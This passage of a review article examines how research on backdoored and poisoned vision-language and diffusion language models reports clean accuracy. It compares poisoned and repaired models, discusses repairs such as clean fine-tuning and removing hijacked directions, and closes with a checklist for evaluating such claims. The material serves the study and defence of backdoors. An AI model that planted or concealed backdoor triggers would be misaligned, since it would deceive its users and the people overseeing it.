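| Ishmam and Thomas, patch, finding COCO captions (Hit@10) | 80.62% | 81.58% | 79.46% | +0.96 points | −2.12 points |
| Ishmam and Thomas, two target classes, finding Flickr30k captions (Hit@10) | 68.37% | 68.14% | 62.12% | −0.23 points | −6.02 points |

The last row is the worst of the 20 comparisons in *Semantic Shield*. In each row of the table where both changes are known, the repair or defence lowered clean accuracy more than the poison did. In seven of the 20 comparisons, though, the poison lowered it more (calculated). Clean accuracy after repair therefore doesn't show whether the poison or the repair caused a drop, or whether the backdoor is gone.

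### Repairing generative models

Repairing a generative model can affect clean accuracy much more. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested plain fine-tuning on clean data as one repair. On Qwen3-VL, this cut one attack's success rate to 0.20%, but the score on visual questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, because a model that answers almost nothing correctly may also fail to give the attacker's answer.

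The paper's own repair method changes only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. It raised the COCO caption score of one poisoned LLaVA model from 107.66 to 130.08, which the paper attributes to undoing damage from the poisoned tuning. If so, the damage was about a sixth of the repaired model's score. But caption scores also depend on wording, and damage can be distinguished from a change of style only by comparison with a model tuned on the same captions without the poison.

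*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a better layout, with scores for a model tuned on clean data, a backdoored model and a repaired one. The repair lowered the backdoored model's average over six benchmarks by at most 0.12. The individual scores still need checking, because gains on some benchmarks can cancel losses on others.

### A checklist for claims about clean accuracy

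For any claim that an attack or a repair preserved clean accuracy, a reader can check the following:

1. Is there a clean control with the same starting weights, data and amount of training? The released checkpoint doesn't count if the poisoned model had further training.
2. How many times did the researchers train each model, and how much did the scores vary?
3. What loss did they decide in advance to call negligible, and does the whole interval for the difference stay within it?
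4. Do the "clean" test images include the attacked class? If they do, look for its recall, and for the number of other images that wrongly get the attacker's label.
5. Could the test have shown a loss at all? Scores near chance or near 100% barely move.
6. Did every model get the same prompts, image preparation and scoring rule?
7. For a repair, are the scores before poisoning, after poisoning and after repair all there, with the attack success rate next to them? A clean model put through the same repair is better still.
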